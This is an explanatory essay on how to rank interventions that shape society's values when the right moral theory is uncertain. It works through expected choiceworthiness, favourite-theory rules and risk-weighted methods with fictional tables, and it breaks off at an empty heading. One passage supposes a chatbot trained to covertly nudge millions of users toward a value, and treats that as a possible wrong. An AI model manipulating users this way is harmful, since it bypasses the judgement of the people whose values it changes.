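# Ranking interventions on society's values under moral uncertainty: expected choiceworthiness, moral parliaments and bargaining

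## Why the worth of a value change depends on moral theory

A value-shaping intervention is an action whose main intended effect is to change what people, institutions or AI systems value. Examples include a campaign against bullfighting, a school course in moral reasoning, and a developer's decision to train a chatbot to value honesty. Funders usually hope that the change will last and improve the future. Whether it improves the future depends partly on history and psychology, and partly on what makes one future better than another. Moral philosophers disagree about what makes a future better, and nobody knows for certain who is right.

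The study of how to choose under moral uncertainty is young. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, counted only one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that treat the question at length, although Catholic theologians debated similar problems from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century. The methods developed so far include weighted averages, votes and bargains between theories. All of them can rank value-shaping interventions, but their rankings can differ.

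### Caring about digital minds

Suppose that a society comes to care about digital minds, computer systems capable of subjective experience. Its laws give weight to their pleasures and pains, and its planners consider their interests when deciding how many to build. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds research, AI, philosophy and forecasting. The median expert gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, and the group estimated a 20% chance that they would be created by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. Many expected the minds' combined capacity for welfare to grow quickly, perhaps matching that of billions of humans within a decade.

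A total utilitarian wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, no matter whose it is. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, list nine ways in which digital minds might turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans can. Software, for instance, is easy to copy and can run much faster than neurons, and its designers could leave out much of the pain that evolution gave animals. In one of their illustrations, the energy that sustains one human for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 times as much life for the same energy, not counting differences in speed or intensity of pleasure. If concern for digital minds leads the society to create and protect happy ones in great numbers, a total utilitarian may well rank that concern above every earlier moral advance.

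Someone with a suffering-focused view, who puts preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness, has reason to worry about the same development. In *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, Magnus Vinding discusses Brian Tomasik's point that people who care about digital sentience in a general way may want as many happy digital minds as possible, and may accept extra suffering to get them. Vinding imagines 10^30 beings who each live a hundred years, and a public that will tolerate one day of the worst suffering for every ten years of sublime happiness. Over 10^32 years of life, that ratio allows more than 10^28 years of the worst suffering. A person who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for such suffering would prefer that the society had stayed indifferent, provided that indifference had kept it from building the minds.

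That proviso matters because an indifferent society might build just as many minds and treat them worse. Vinding expects wider moral concern to do more good than harm, though less reliably than promoting concern for suffering itself. A suffering-focused theory therefore doesn't determine whether the change is good or bad without a forecast of its effects. But on some forecasts, such as many happy minds and a small miserable minority, a total utilitarian would call the change good and a strict suffering-focused thinker would call it bad, even though they agree about everything that will happen.

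Not all human-centred objections are about morality. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech to a Vatican meeting on AI, Pope Leo XIV (2026) called machines tools, not persons. He said that AI systems do not experience joy or pain, and that giving them rights risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving people who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity. If he is right about joy and pain, a total utilitarian should also think the society's concern for machines is misplaced, because much of the dispute is about what the machines are.

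People who agree that AIs are sentient can still disagree about how much moral concern to give them. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) accepts that AIs might be sentient but objects to impartial concern. If AIs can get more pleasure than humans from each watt of power, impartiality favours giving them the resources, even if humans would not survive. The essay proposes instead that each individual weight the wellbeing of others by how closely connected they are. On that view, people could extend some moral consideration to AIs, so modest concern for digital minds might be mildly good, while fully impartial concern might be catastrophic.

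People can also agree on whether a change is good or bad but disagree enormously about how good or bad it is. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people." Someone who accepts it sees no gain in creating blissful new minds. For that person, the society's concern does good only through how the society treats minds that would exist anyway, which may be a tiny part of the good the utilitarian counts.

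### Theories, credences and choiceworthiness

A moral theory, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use the term, ranks a person's options by the strength of the moral reasons for each. It can be a complete system, such as utilitarianism, or a single contested claim, such as that killing is worse than letting die. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which theory is correct, rather than about the facts. A person's credence in a theory is the probability she assigns to its being true. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, all things considered, according to a given theory.

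In one example, a doctor named Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would leave Anne with 50 units of welfare or Charlotte with 100. If Susan splits it, each ends up with 49. She is certain that welfare simply adds up, but she gives equal credence to two theories about whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts.

| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (credence 0.5) | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully (credence 0.5) |
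|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug is wrong on both theories, but only by one unit on the left and two on the right, while either of the other options risks a loss of about fifty. Susan knows every relevant fact about the drug and the patients, but not how much Charlotte matters. A society could likewise know that a digital mind is conscious without knowing how much it matters.

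In this case choiceworthiness is the total of the welfare that counts, because Susan is sure that nothing else matters. On many theories, though, an option's choiceworthiness differs from the goodness of its outcome, because it can also reflect the means a person uses, the promises she breaks and the rights she overrides.

Suppose a company wants the public to care about digital minds. It could publish its arguments and pay for debates, or it could train its chatbot to nudge millions of users toward that concern without telling them. If both routes would produce exactly the same public values and no other effects, a total utilitarian would rate them equally. A Kantian might welcome the new values and still think the covert route seriously wrong, because it bypasses the judgement of the people whose values it changes.

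Shulman and Bostrom consider building digital minds that would reliably support the rights and privileges of existing humans. They think the resulting arrangement could be defensible as a compromise, but ask whether it is objectionable to engineer a mind's preferences so precisely that its consent is assured. Few people mind when parents and schools pass on norms through education, dialogue and admonishment. A proposal to instil particular dispositions by altering sperm and eggs would be more controversial, even with the practical risks set aside. An analyst who scores interventions only by the values they produce excludes such objections from the start.

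### Significance, persistence and contingency

For the outcome side there is a convenient formula. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, consider some feature of the world, such as a widely held value, and an event that affects it. Let V be the total value that the feature contributes, given the event, and T the length of time it lasts. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences that the event makes to each, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

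- Significance = ΔV / ΔT, the value per unit of time that the event adds
- Persistence = T
- Contingency = ΔT / T, the share of the duration that is due to the event

Multiplied together, the three factors give ΔV, the change in value.

Their worked case has four periods, in which the feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units if present. It is present in periods 2 and 3 without the event and in all four with it, so persistence is 4 and contingency is 1/2. The two extra periods, 1 and 4, contribute 1 + 8 = 9 units, so significance is their average, 9/2. Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency gives 9/2 × 4 × 1/2 = 9.

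Now suppose the feature is a society's concern for digital minds. A utilitarian and a critic could in principle agree that the concern will last four periods and that half of this is due to the campaign, since those are questions for historians and forecasters. Their moral theories disagree about significance. A critic who thinks that the concern does harm at the same rate enters −1, −2, −4 and −8, gets a significance of −9/2, and ends with −9.

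Suppose the campaign entrenches the concern for a fifth period, worth 16. Persistence rises to 5, contingency to 3/5 and significance to 25/3, so the change in value rises to 25. For the critic it is −25. The extra period widened the gap between the two assessments from 18 units to 50, although it gave nobody a new reason to think the concern good or bad. Advocates tend to present long-lasting effects as a merit. For example, Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, recommend widening moral concern as a promising way to affect the far future. But if an advocate is wrong about whether the change is good, a longer-lasting effect does more harm.

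Factual uncertainty can mislead here too. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder handle it by replacing V and T with their expected values, and they warn against averaging each factor separately and then multiplying. Suppose a new moral concern has an even chance of adding 1 unit of value a century for 10 centuries, or of reducing value by 1 unit a century for 100 centuries because the people who profit from it defend it. It would never have arisen otherwise, so its contingency is 1. Its average significance is zero, so multiplying the averages gives zero, but the expected change in value is (10 − 100) / 2 = −45.

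The formula suits events that mainly change how long a feature lasts. If an intervention deepens a concern that the society already has without changing how long it lasts, ΔT is zero and significance is undefined. For such cases, the framework has an alternative version in which significance is V/T and contingency is ΔV/V. In the four-period case this gives 15/4 × 4 × 3/5, which is 9 again. This version makes moral theories harder to compare because value appears in two of the factors, so a moral disagreement can affect contingency without being noticed. Neither version has a term for objectionable means, so a theory's ban on manipulation has to be entered separately.

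### Why not simply act on one's own theory?

A convinced utilitarian could use the utilitarian figure for significance and act on the result. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think few people are entitled to be that certain, because ethics is hard and equally thoughtful people disagree about it. People also tend to be overconfident. In the research the three cite, subjects who say they are 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time. Those studies used questions with checkable answers, so applying them to ethics is an inference, though a reasonable one. Philosophers call the policy of following whichever theory one finds most credible My Favourite Theory. It has further problems, which are covered under expected choiceworthiness.

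Not everyone accepts that moral uncertainty should change what a person does. The philosopher Brian Weatherson argues that a good person cares about the needy, or about keeping promises, and that caring about rightness as such is a kind of fetish. On this view, people ought to do what the true moral theory requires. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that a good person can care both about these things and about rightness. Even if Weatherson is right about what makes an act right, his view is of little use to a funder who has to choose this year without knowing which theory is true.

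A political objection would also apply even to someone whose moral theory was correct. AI Frontiers argues that the moral views of people at AI companies are far from representative, and that a small group should not gamble with everyone's future. This objection also applies to the essay's own suggestions that AIs follow commonsense morality and that the US government may one day block utilitarian influence inside the companies. Both are interventions on values, and they rest on a moral view that many people reject.

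Someone who consults only one moral theory can also miss good options. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds, and giving 99.99% to the minds and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as the best option. From an ordinary human standpoint, it may be over 90% as good as keeping everything, since digital minds would make the world much richer. Yet a strict utilitarian would reject it. It is also unclear whether anyone could maintain such a bargain. AI Frontiers doubts that people can control outcomes so precisely, and Shulman and Bostrom regard stability as the harder problem.

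Ranking interventions across several theories takes four steps. First, the analyst builds a table like Susan's, with a row for each intervention, a column for each theory, a credence at the head of each column and a choiceworthiness score in each cell. Second, she puts the theories on one scale. Susan could skip this step because both of her theories measure human welfare in the same units, but utilitarian and Kantian scores have no common unit. Third, she aggregates the columns into a single ranking with an average, a vote or a bargain. Fourth, she varies the credences, the scale and the method, and checks which interventions keep their rank.

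## Building the table of interventions, theories and scores

Suppose a foundation can afford one of three equally costly interventions. It could promote wider concern, meaning more regard for sentient beings whom people now mostly ignore, a strategy the Sentience Institute calls moral circle expansion. It could promote reflection by paying for courses and public debates in which people examine their own values. It could promote one doctrine, total utilitarianism. Or it could do none of these.

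The staff divide their credence among three theories. Two are the total utilitarian and suffering-focused views described above. The third is human-centred. An example in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) uses a similar theory, on which only human welfare has moral significance. The scores below are fictional.

| Intervention | Total utilitarian (credence 0.3) | Suffering-focused (credence 0.2) | Human-centred (credence 0.5) |
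|---|---|---|---|
| Wider concern | 20 | 30 | −2 |
| Reflection | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| One doctrine | 100 | −60 | −4 |
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A total utilitarian welcomes wider moral concern because decisions would then count the happiness of more beings, and welcomes reflection because it exposes mistakes about what makes lives go well. Spreading the doctrine scores highest in this column because people who adopt it would aim directly at the largest sum of wellbeing.

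On the suffering-focused view, wider concern is good because fewer animals and digital minds would suffer from neglect, and reflection is good because some people who think hard about suffering give it more weight. The doctrine is bad because its converts would fill space with minds and accept a great deal of misery to create more happiness. Brian Tomasik writes on his website, Reducing Suffering, that he has mixed feelings even about preventing human extinction, because he thinks settling space could create suffering on an astronomical scale.

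On the human-centred view, wider concern is slightly bad because it diverts resources from people, and the doctrine is worse because it diverts more. Reflection is good because people who examine their values run their lives and institutions better. The last row is all zeros because the foundation measures the other rows against it.

### From values to futures

Scoring the outcome "people care more about animals" requires a forecast of what those people will do. Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* lists three assumptions that such a forecast needs. First, the campaign must increase the number of people who hold the value, but it could provoke a backlash that leaves its cause no better off. Second, those people must act better as a result. Many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, which Baumann offers as a possible case of better values leading to worse actions.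 Third, human values must have some influence over the future, but economic competition or uncontrolled AI might leave them with little.

It is therefore best to describe a value change as a shift in the probabilities of different futures, after allowing for backlash and other side effects. A theory's score for the change is then

score = Σ Δp(F) · v(F) + m

where Δp(F) is the change in the probability of future F, v(F) is the value of F on that theory, and m is the theory's verdict on the means. In the case of the covert chatbot, m is zero for a total utilitarian but may be large and negative for a Kantian. In the running example the foundation uses only open argument, so m is zero everywhere. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scores projects differently, as a later section explains.

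### Scores from gambles

The values v(F) must measure how much better one future is than another, because a ranking alone is not enough to calculate an average. Preferences between gambles can supply that information. If someone is indifferent between saving one person for certain and an even chance of saving two people or nobody, then going from one life saved to two is as big an improvement for her as going from none to one.

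In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) applies this method to the whole future. He gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means roughly what humanity would achieve if things went better than in 99.99% of cases. The value of any other future F is the probability p at which F for certain is as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise.

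A future F that is worse than extinction needs a different gamble, since no p between 0 and 1 would fit. One can look for the probability p at which extinction is as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and F otherwise. Then p + (1 − p) · v(F) = 0, so v(F) = −p / (1 − p). If p is 1/3, v(F) is −0.5.

The scores in the wider-concern row can come from gambles like these. Suppose the campaign moves one percentage point of probability from a future of narrow concern to a future of wide concern, and each point in the table is worth a ten-thousandth of the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future.

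| | Total utilitarian | Suffering-focused | Human-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of narrow-concern future | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Value of wide-concern future | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.48 |
| Difference × 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 | −0.0002 |
| Score in points | 20 | 30 | −2 |

The three theories use the same forecast and differ only in how they value the two futures. Setting the two anchors at 0 and 1 in every column only fixes the units within each column. It doesn't establish that a point is worth the same in each. This problem arises even between similar theories. Bostrom (2009) imagines an act that adds 5 units to total happiness and lowers average happiness by 2, and asks what someone torn between total and average utilitarianism should do. For now, the running example treats a point as worth the same in every column.

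The same technique can be used to estimate m. Suppose someone would accept covert persuasion only if it moved at least half a percentage point of probability from extinction to the best feasible future. That improvement is worth 50 points, so her m is −50. If no improvement would be enough, m has no finite value.

Absolute prohibitions are one of several things this method can't handle. It works only if a theory's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. One of these, completeness, requires that any two prospects be comparable, but some people think that certain goods, such as liberty and happiness, can't always be weighed against each other. MacAskill sets such views aside and concedes that this is a substantial assumption. Another axiom, continuity, requires that for any three options, some gamble between the best and the worst be as good as the middle one. MacAskill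 and colleagues think that Kant's ethics violates it. Kant ranks murder below lying and lying below failing to help someone in need, but they see no sense in asking which gap is larger. Theories built to match common-sense intuitions can also violate the axioms, because those intuitions violate them in well-known puzzles about risk. An analyst shouldn't invent numbers for any of these theories. The theories can still rank the rows, and voting methods can use those rankings.

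A strict suffering-focused theory can satisfy every axiom and still be hard to put on the scale. If the theory holds that no feasible future is better than extinction, the two anchors may have the same value, which would make the scale unusable. The analyst then needs another pair of outcomes, one clearly better than the other. The running example avoids this problem by assuming a milder view, on which some futures are better than an empty one.

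### Choosing the columns

Utilitarians disagree about whether happiness or satisfied preferences matter and whose welfare counts, among other things, so a table could have dozens of utilitarian columns. Newberry and Ord's example, in which a woman named Kira chooses dinner, has three. The first counts only human welfare, the second also counts the welfare of many animals but treats that of clams as negligible, and the third counts the welfare of all animals. They need separate columns because each recommends a different dish when Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, but one column would be enough if her only options were two lentil curries.

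Splitting a theory can change the result under the My Favourite Theory rule. In the running example, the favourite is the human-centred theory, at 0.5, and its top choice is reflection. Suppose the staff notice two versions of this theory, which differ over a remote question about medical ethics but give the same scores here, and assign 0.25 to each. Total utilitarianism, at 0.3, becomes the favourite, and the foundation should fund the doctrine instead, even though nobody has changed their mind about anything relevant. Newberry and Ord describe a more extreme case, in which someone has 9% credence in each of ten versions of utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. Under the rule, she should be an egoist, even though she is 90% sure that egoism is wrong.

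The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, propose to treat two theories as one only if a person is certain that she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that on this test almost everyone has only a tiny credence in her favourite theory. In their example, Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off matter more. The versions differ slightly in how much more. All 98 recommend the more equal of her two options, but My Favourite Theory recommends the other because utilitarianism is the single theory in which she has the most credence.

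A credence-weighted average doesn't have this problem. If a theory with credence 0.5 gives an option 6 points, it contributes 3 points to the average, and two versions with credence 0.25 contribute 1.5 each. Versions with different scores can also share a column without changing the average if the analyst enters their credence-weighted mean. But merging them removes a disagreement that might matter in a vote or a bargain, so it is safer to merge only versions whose scores match in every row.

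The opposite mistake is to weight every column equally instead of assigning credences. A team that lists three kinds of utilitarianism, one suffering-focused view and one human-centred view would then give utilitarianism 60% of the weight merely because utilitarians have written down more variants. To avoid this, the team can first assign credences to broad families of theories, then divide each family's share among its members.

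### Setting the credences

The credences could be either the ones the staff actually have or the ones the evidence supports. MacAskill and colleagues leave this open, and add that their approach doesn't depend on exact figures. They warn against counting an objection twice. If a theory seems too demanding to be true, that is a reason to lower the credence in it, but not a further reason to reject the method that uses the credence.

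In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) want to align AI systems with a society's values, and they treat a theory's credence as a stand-in for the share of people who endorse it. A public body might reasonably weight theories this way, but a theory's popularity is not the probability that it is true. The difference matters a great deal when the intervention is a campaign to make a theory popular. If the foundation took its credences from polls, a successful campaign for total utilitarianism would raise that theory's weight in the next round of funding, even if the campaign had given no one a good reason to believe it. The foundation's credences should instead respond to arguments and evidence, and winning converts is at best weak evidence.

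Szabo and Modgil also argue that credences should vary with context, and even from one option to another. Rules are quick to apply, whereas a utilitarian forecast made in a hurry may be worthless. In unfamiliar situations, though, rules may be the weaker guide, as when a ban on vehicles in a park keeps out an ambulance. They therefore multiply each theory's initial credence by a factor for how well suited the theory is to judging each option, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

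In one example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. An act utilitarian, who judges each act by its consequences, prefers saving the insulin, because a blockade has cut off supplies and many diabetics may need it. A two-level utilitarian, who normally follows rules and calculates only when no rule applies, also prefers saving the insulin. The initial credences are 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in the two-level theory. Every judgement that needs a forecast gets a factor of 0.1, because the robot has little computing power. The two-level theory's judgement about the patient rests on a simple rule about saving lives, so it keeps a factor of 1.

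| Theory | Credence for insulin | Score for insulin | Credence for patient | Score for patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The patient wins, although both theories favour the insulin. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too. The violation couldn't happen if both options had the same credences, because a weighted average of positive differences is always positive. Szabo and Modgil prove that it can arise whenever one theory's score for the worse option exceeds another theory's score for the better one, as 3 exceeds 1 here, provided that context can shift the credences freely enough.

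Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's case, the insulin's average draws mostly on the theory with low scores, while the patient's average draws mostly on the theory with high scores. They conclude that methods that ignore context are at fault and that the violation isn't a defect.

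That is hard to accept for credences in the sense used here. A robot's lack of computing power is a reason to be unsure how many people the insulin would save, not evidence that utilitarianism is false. That uncertainty belongs in the score for the insulin. The proposal makes more sense if credences measure public support, since people who endorse utilitarianism in a tidy thought experiment may not want a machine to apply it with bad forecasts.

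The same thing could happen to the foundation. Suppose it also considers a smaller reflection programme, which scores 27, 9 and 5. The full programme scores higher under every theory. But the staff find its long-term effects harder to predict, so they shift the credences to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for that row alone. The full programme then averages 8.8 and the smaller one 12.4. The running example therefore uses the same credences in every row, and any doubts about forecasts go into the scores.

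### Why theories favour their own spread

Tomasik explains the 100 in the table in an essay about a utilitarian named Bob, who values a universe full of matter arranged to produce happiness at 1 and an empty universe at 0. A universe filled with what most other people want is so inefficient at producing happiness that he values it at roughly 0 as well. Let P be the chance that humanity colonises space, and U/N the fraction of influential people who share Bob's aim. If he raises P by X per cent, he gains X% · P · U/N. If he raises the number of supporters by Y per cent, he gains Y% · P · U/N, so the two gains differ only in X and Y. Tomasik guesses that an organisation with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to achieve an X of 0.1, but could plausibly achieve a Y of 1, 5 or 10.

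These are guesses, and the advantage shrinks if other futures have some value for Bob or if his view is already common. The argument's structure matters more here than its numbers, because it works for almost any value. Tomasik applies it to people who want many happy copies of themselves, more proofs in number theory, more converts to Christianity or more cheesecake. Baumann similarly argues that winning people over to a value system seems "robustly positive" for that system, since they will generally go on to promote it.

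A table with one propaganda row for each theory would therefore have its highest scores along the diagonal. If the other cells were small, a campaign's average would be close to the theory's credence multiplied by the stakes it assigns. In the running example, propaganda for the doctrine gains 0.3 × 100 = 30 points from its own column. A campaign for human-centred ethics that scored 10 in its own column would gain only 0.5 × 10 = 5, although the staff think that theory more likely to be true. So the table can favour propaganda for whichever theory has the most credence or assigns the highest stakes.

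The score of 100 is defensible, because if total utilitarianism is true, a world that follows it may be much better, and the credence of 0.3 already discounts for the chance that it is false. The distortion comes from omissions, so an analyst who lists a campaign for her favourite theory should also list campaigns for its rivals and fill in the other columns with equal care. She should also allow for counter-campaigns. *Against moral advocacy* (Christiano 2013) argues that changing society's long-term values would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. On Baumann's account of the argument, rival groups' campaigns cancel each other out. If counter-campaigns cancelled half of the doctrine's effect, its score would fall from 100 to 50.

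Baumann doubts that most advocacy is so futile, because values are rarely exact opposites and some advocacy helps people to think. Tomasik has moved towards Christiano's view. He now disagrees with his own essay where it encourages people to work against each other, and thinks that purely self-promotional campaigns waste resources that could go to mutually beneficial projects. He still welcomes arguments and thought experiments that help people discover what they care about.

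Some theories are self-effacing, meaning that by their own standards things go better when people don't believe them. Utilitarianism may be partly self-effacing. According to *Effective altruism in a non-ideal world*, careful utilitarian reasoning is useful for motivating people who already have a cosmopolitan outlook and are willing to follow complicated arguments. If this reasoning would confuse or repel everyone else, a total utilitarian should score a campaign for simple kindness above a campaign for utilitarianism.

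A ban on manipulation has a similar effect through m. A Kantian who would welcome the spread of Kant's ethics by argument should give a low score to a chatbot that spread it covertly. Other people object to fixing the future's values at all. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* urges the developers of advanced AI to avoid locking in humanity's present moral opinions, and MacAskill thinks that committing now to one vision of the future would be a great mistake. Someone whose theory includes that objection would give a lower score to any campaign designed to be irreversible, including one for her own opinions.

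Reflection poses the opposite problem, since it can look worthless to everyone. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Value uncertainty and the singleton scenario* (2010) pictures the theories as members of a parliament, with a button that stands for moral inquiry. Pressing it will raise some members' share of the votes and lower others'. If all members use the same forecast, none can expect to gain votes, because a rational person can't expect new evidence to move her credence in a particular direction. So no member would give up much to press the button, although finding out what is right seems very valuable. The commenter suggests that each member should make predictions assuming its own values are correct.

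In the table, this means using the probability of each future given that the column's theory is true. The scores are then coherent, but this raises reflection's scores only if careful thought tends to lead people towards the correct theory. If temperament and upbringing determine where it leads them, assuming the theory is true changes nothing, and the total utilitarian's score of 30 for reflection must come from other benefits, such as fewer mistakes about what makes lives go well.

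## Computing expected choiceworthiness

With credences and scores in place, the foundation can work out a weighted average for each intervention. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

EC(A) = Σ P(Tᵢ) · CWᵢ(A)

where P(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory Tᵢ and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means choosing the option with the highest EC. Each cell below is a theory's score multiplied by its credence.

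| Intervention | Total utilitarian (0.3) | Suffering-focused (0.2) | Human-centred (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctrine | 30 | −12 | −2 | 16 |
| Reflection | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Wider concern | 6 | 6 | −1 | 11 |
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The campaign for total utilitarianism ranks first under MEC, even though the staff have 70% credence in theories on which it is worse than doing nothing. It scores 70 points higher than reflection on the total utilitarian view, 70 lower on the suffering-focused view and 10 lower on the human-centred view. Weighted by credence, these differences give the campaign a lead of only 2 points. Moving 1.5 percentage points of credence from total utilitarianism to the suffering-focused view would put reflection first.

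*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends the rule only under two conditions. One is that each theory measures choiceworthiness on an interval scale. On such a scale, the sizes of the gaps between options are meaningful, as with temperatures, but the zero point can be anywhere. If the staff added 50 to every score in the human-centred column, every average would rise by 25 and the ranking would stay the same.

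The other condition is that gaps are comparable across theories, so that it makes sense to ask whether 10 points on the human-centred view matter as much as 10 points on the total utilitarian view. Multiplying one theory's column by a positive number doesn't change that theory's judgements, but it can change which intervention ranks first overall. MacAskill and Ord think the right comparison is sometimes obvious. For example, utilitarianism and a variant that ignores Richard Nixon's wellbeing agree about everybody else, so a unit of anybody else's wellbeing is worth the same on both. Total and average utilitarianism may not be comparable at all, and MacAskill and Ord don't recommend MEC where comparison fails.

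### My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option

Under My Favourite Theory, the foundation would fund reflection. A related rule, My Favourite Option, is to choose the option most likely to be right. The foundation would also fund reflection under this rule, because reflection has a 50% chance of being the best option, compared with 30% for the doctrine and 20% for wider concern.

Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, imagines a lottery winner torn between giving money to an effective malaria charity and giving it to close relatives. On an impartial view, with credence 0.4, the charity scores 1,000 and the family 10. On a view that emphasises family ties, with credence 0.6, the charity scores 40 and the family 60. Both rules favour the family, but the credence-weighted averages are 424 for the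 charity and 40 for the family. If the scores are right, following either rule means giving up a possible gain of 990 to avoid a possible loss of 20.

My Favourite Option has one advantage over My Favourite Theory, in that its recommendations don't depend on how finely one divides the theories. Tracy, torn between utilitarianism and 98 versions of prioritarianism, would choose the more equal option because it is 98% likely to be right. But the rule can lead someone to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, as with MacAskill and Ord's example of Ursula, whose credence is split almost evenly between three theories.

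| Theory and credence | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Score for A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (0.33) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Theory 2 (0.33) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Theory 3 (0.34) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Ursula starts with A and swaps it for B because B is better on two of the three theories. For the same reason, she then swaps B for C, and C for A′, which is worse than A on every theory. If the scores are comparable, under MEC she would refuse the first swap, since A averages 3.00 and B only 2.68.

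In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) uses this flaw to defend the rule he and Olle Torpman once supported. He argues that anyone who objects that Tracy is 98% sure to do wrong by following utilitarianism is relying on a form of My Favourite Option, and so faces the same circles. He adds that anyone who feels that the 98 versions belong together has found a sensible way to group theories, which My Favourite Theory could adopt. MacAskill and colleagues, answering an unpublished version of this argument, deny relying on any principle against doing what is almost certainly wrong, since MEC itself sometimes recommends such acts. They just find it obvious that Tracy should choose the more equal option.

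Gustafsson also thinks that the complaint about stakes does not defeat My Favourite Theory, because it assumes that scores from different theories are comparable. He gave up the rule for a different reason, which requires no such comparison. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and knows that a new paper will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. She must then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory that the paper supports and 1 on the other. Under My Favourite Theory, she should take the risky option whichever theory the paper supports.

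If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the paper supports it. The expected value of her policy on that theory is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and it is the same if the second theory is true. Always taking the safe option would give her 4 on either theory. So she knows her policy is worse in expectation whichever theory is true.

My Favourite Option has the same defect, as do several methods that avoid comparisons by voting or by rescaling each theory's scores. She could avoid it by fixing her plan in advance, but then she would have to ignore the new argument. MEC avoids this defect as long as she keeps the same exchange rate between the theories throughout. Gustafsson considers any such rate arbitrary but concludes that MEC might still be the best approach available. His case is especially relevant to a foundation that pays for moral reflection, since it expects its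 own credences to change.

### Options that are best on no theory

Under both favourite rules, the winning option is always best according to at least one theory. The philosopher Frank Jackson's cases suggest that this restriction is a mistake. In one, a patient has one of two conditions, which the doctor thinks are equally likely. One drug completely cures the first condition but kills patients who have the second, and another drug does the reverse. A third drug almost completely cures either condition. The doctor would be reckless to prescribe either of the first two drugs, even though she knows that one of them is the best drug for this patient.

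Susan's choice between treating Anne and treating the chimpanzee Charlotte is a Jackson case involving moral uncertainty. Splitting the vial between them is second best on both theories, but its expected choiceworthiness is 73.5, compared with 50 for giving the whole vial to either patient.

The foundation could face one too. Suppose it receives a fourth proposal, a debating programme that spends much of its time on animals and digital minds, and the staff score it at 40, 25 and 5. It is second best on every theory, and its weighted average of 19.5 beats the doctrine's 16. My Favourite Option could never select it, because it has no chance of being the best. An analyst who listed only each theory's top recommendation would have left it out of the table.

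Jackson cases count against rules that choose only among the theories' top options. They don't establish that a plain average is correct, because a more cautious rule would also pick the middle option. MacAskill and Ord accept this. They mainly claim that people should handle moral uncertainty the same way they should handle uncertainty about facts, whatever the right way to do that is. They use the plain average because it is standard, but they are open to the philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, which allows for risk aversion.

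Buchak's method starts with an option's worst score and adds each step up to the next higher score, weighted by a function of the probability of scoring at least that high. A cautious person might use the square of the probability. The doctrine's worst score is −60. It has a 0.8 chance of scoring at least −4, a step of 56, and a 0.3 chance of scoring 100, a further step of 104. The doctrine's value is therefore −60 + 0.64 × 56 + 0.09 × 104 = −14.8. Reflection gets 6 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.09 × 20 = 8.8, and wider concern gets 3.9. With this weighting, the doctrine ranks last, below doing nothing.

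### Moral uncertainty and uncertainty about facts

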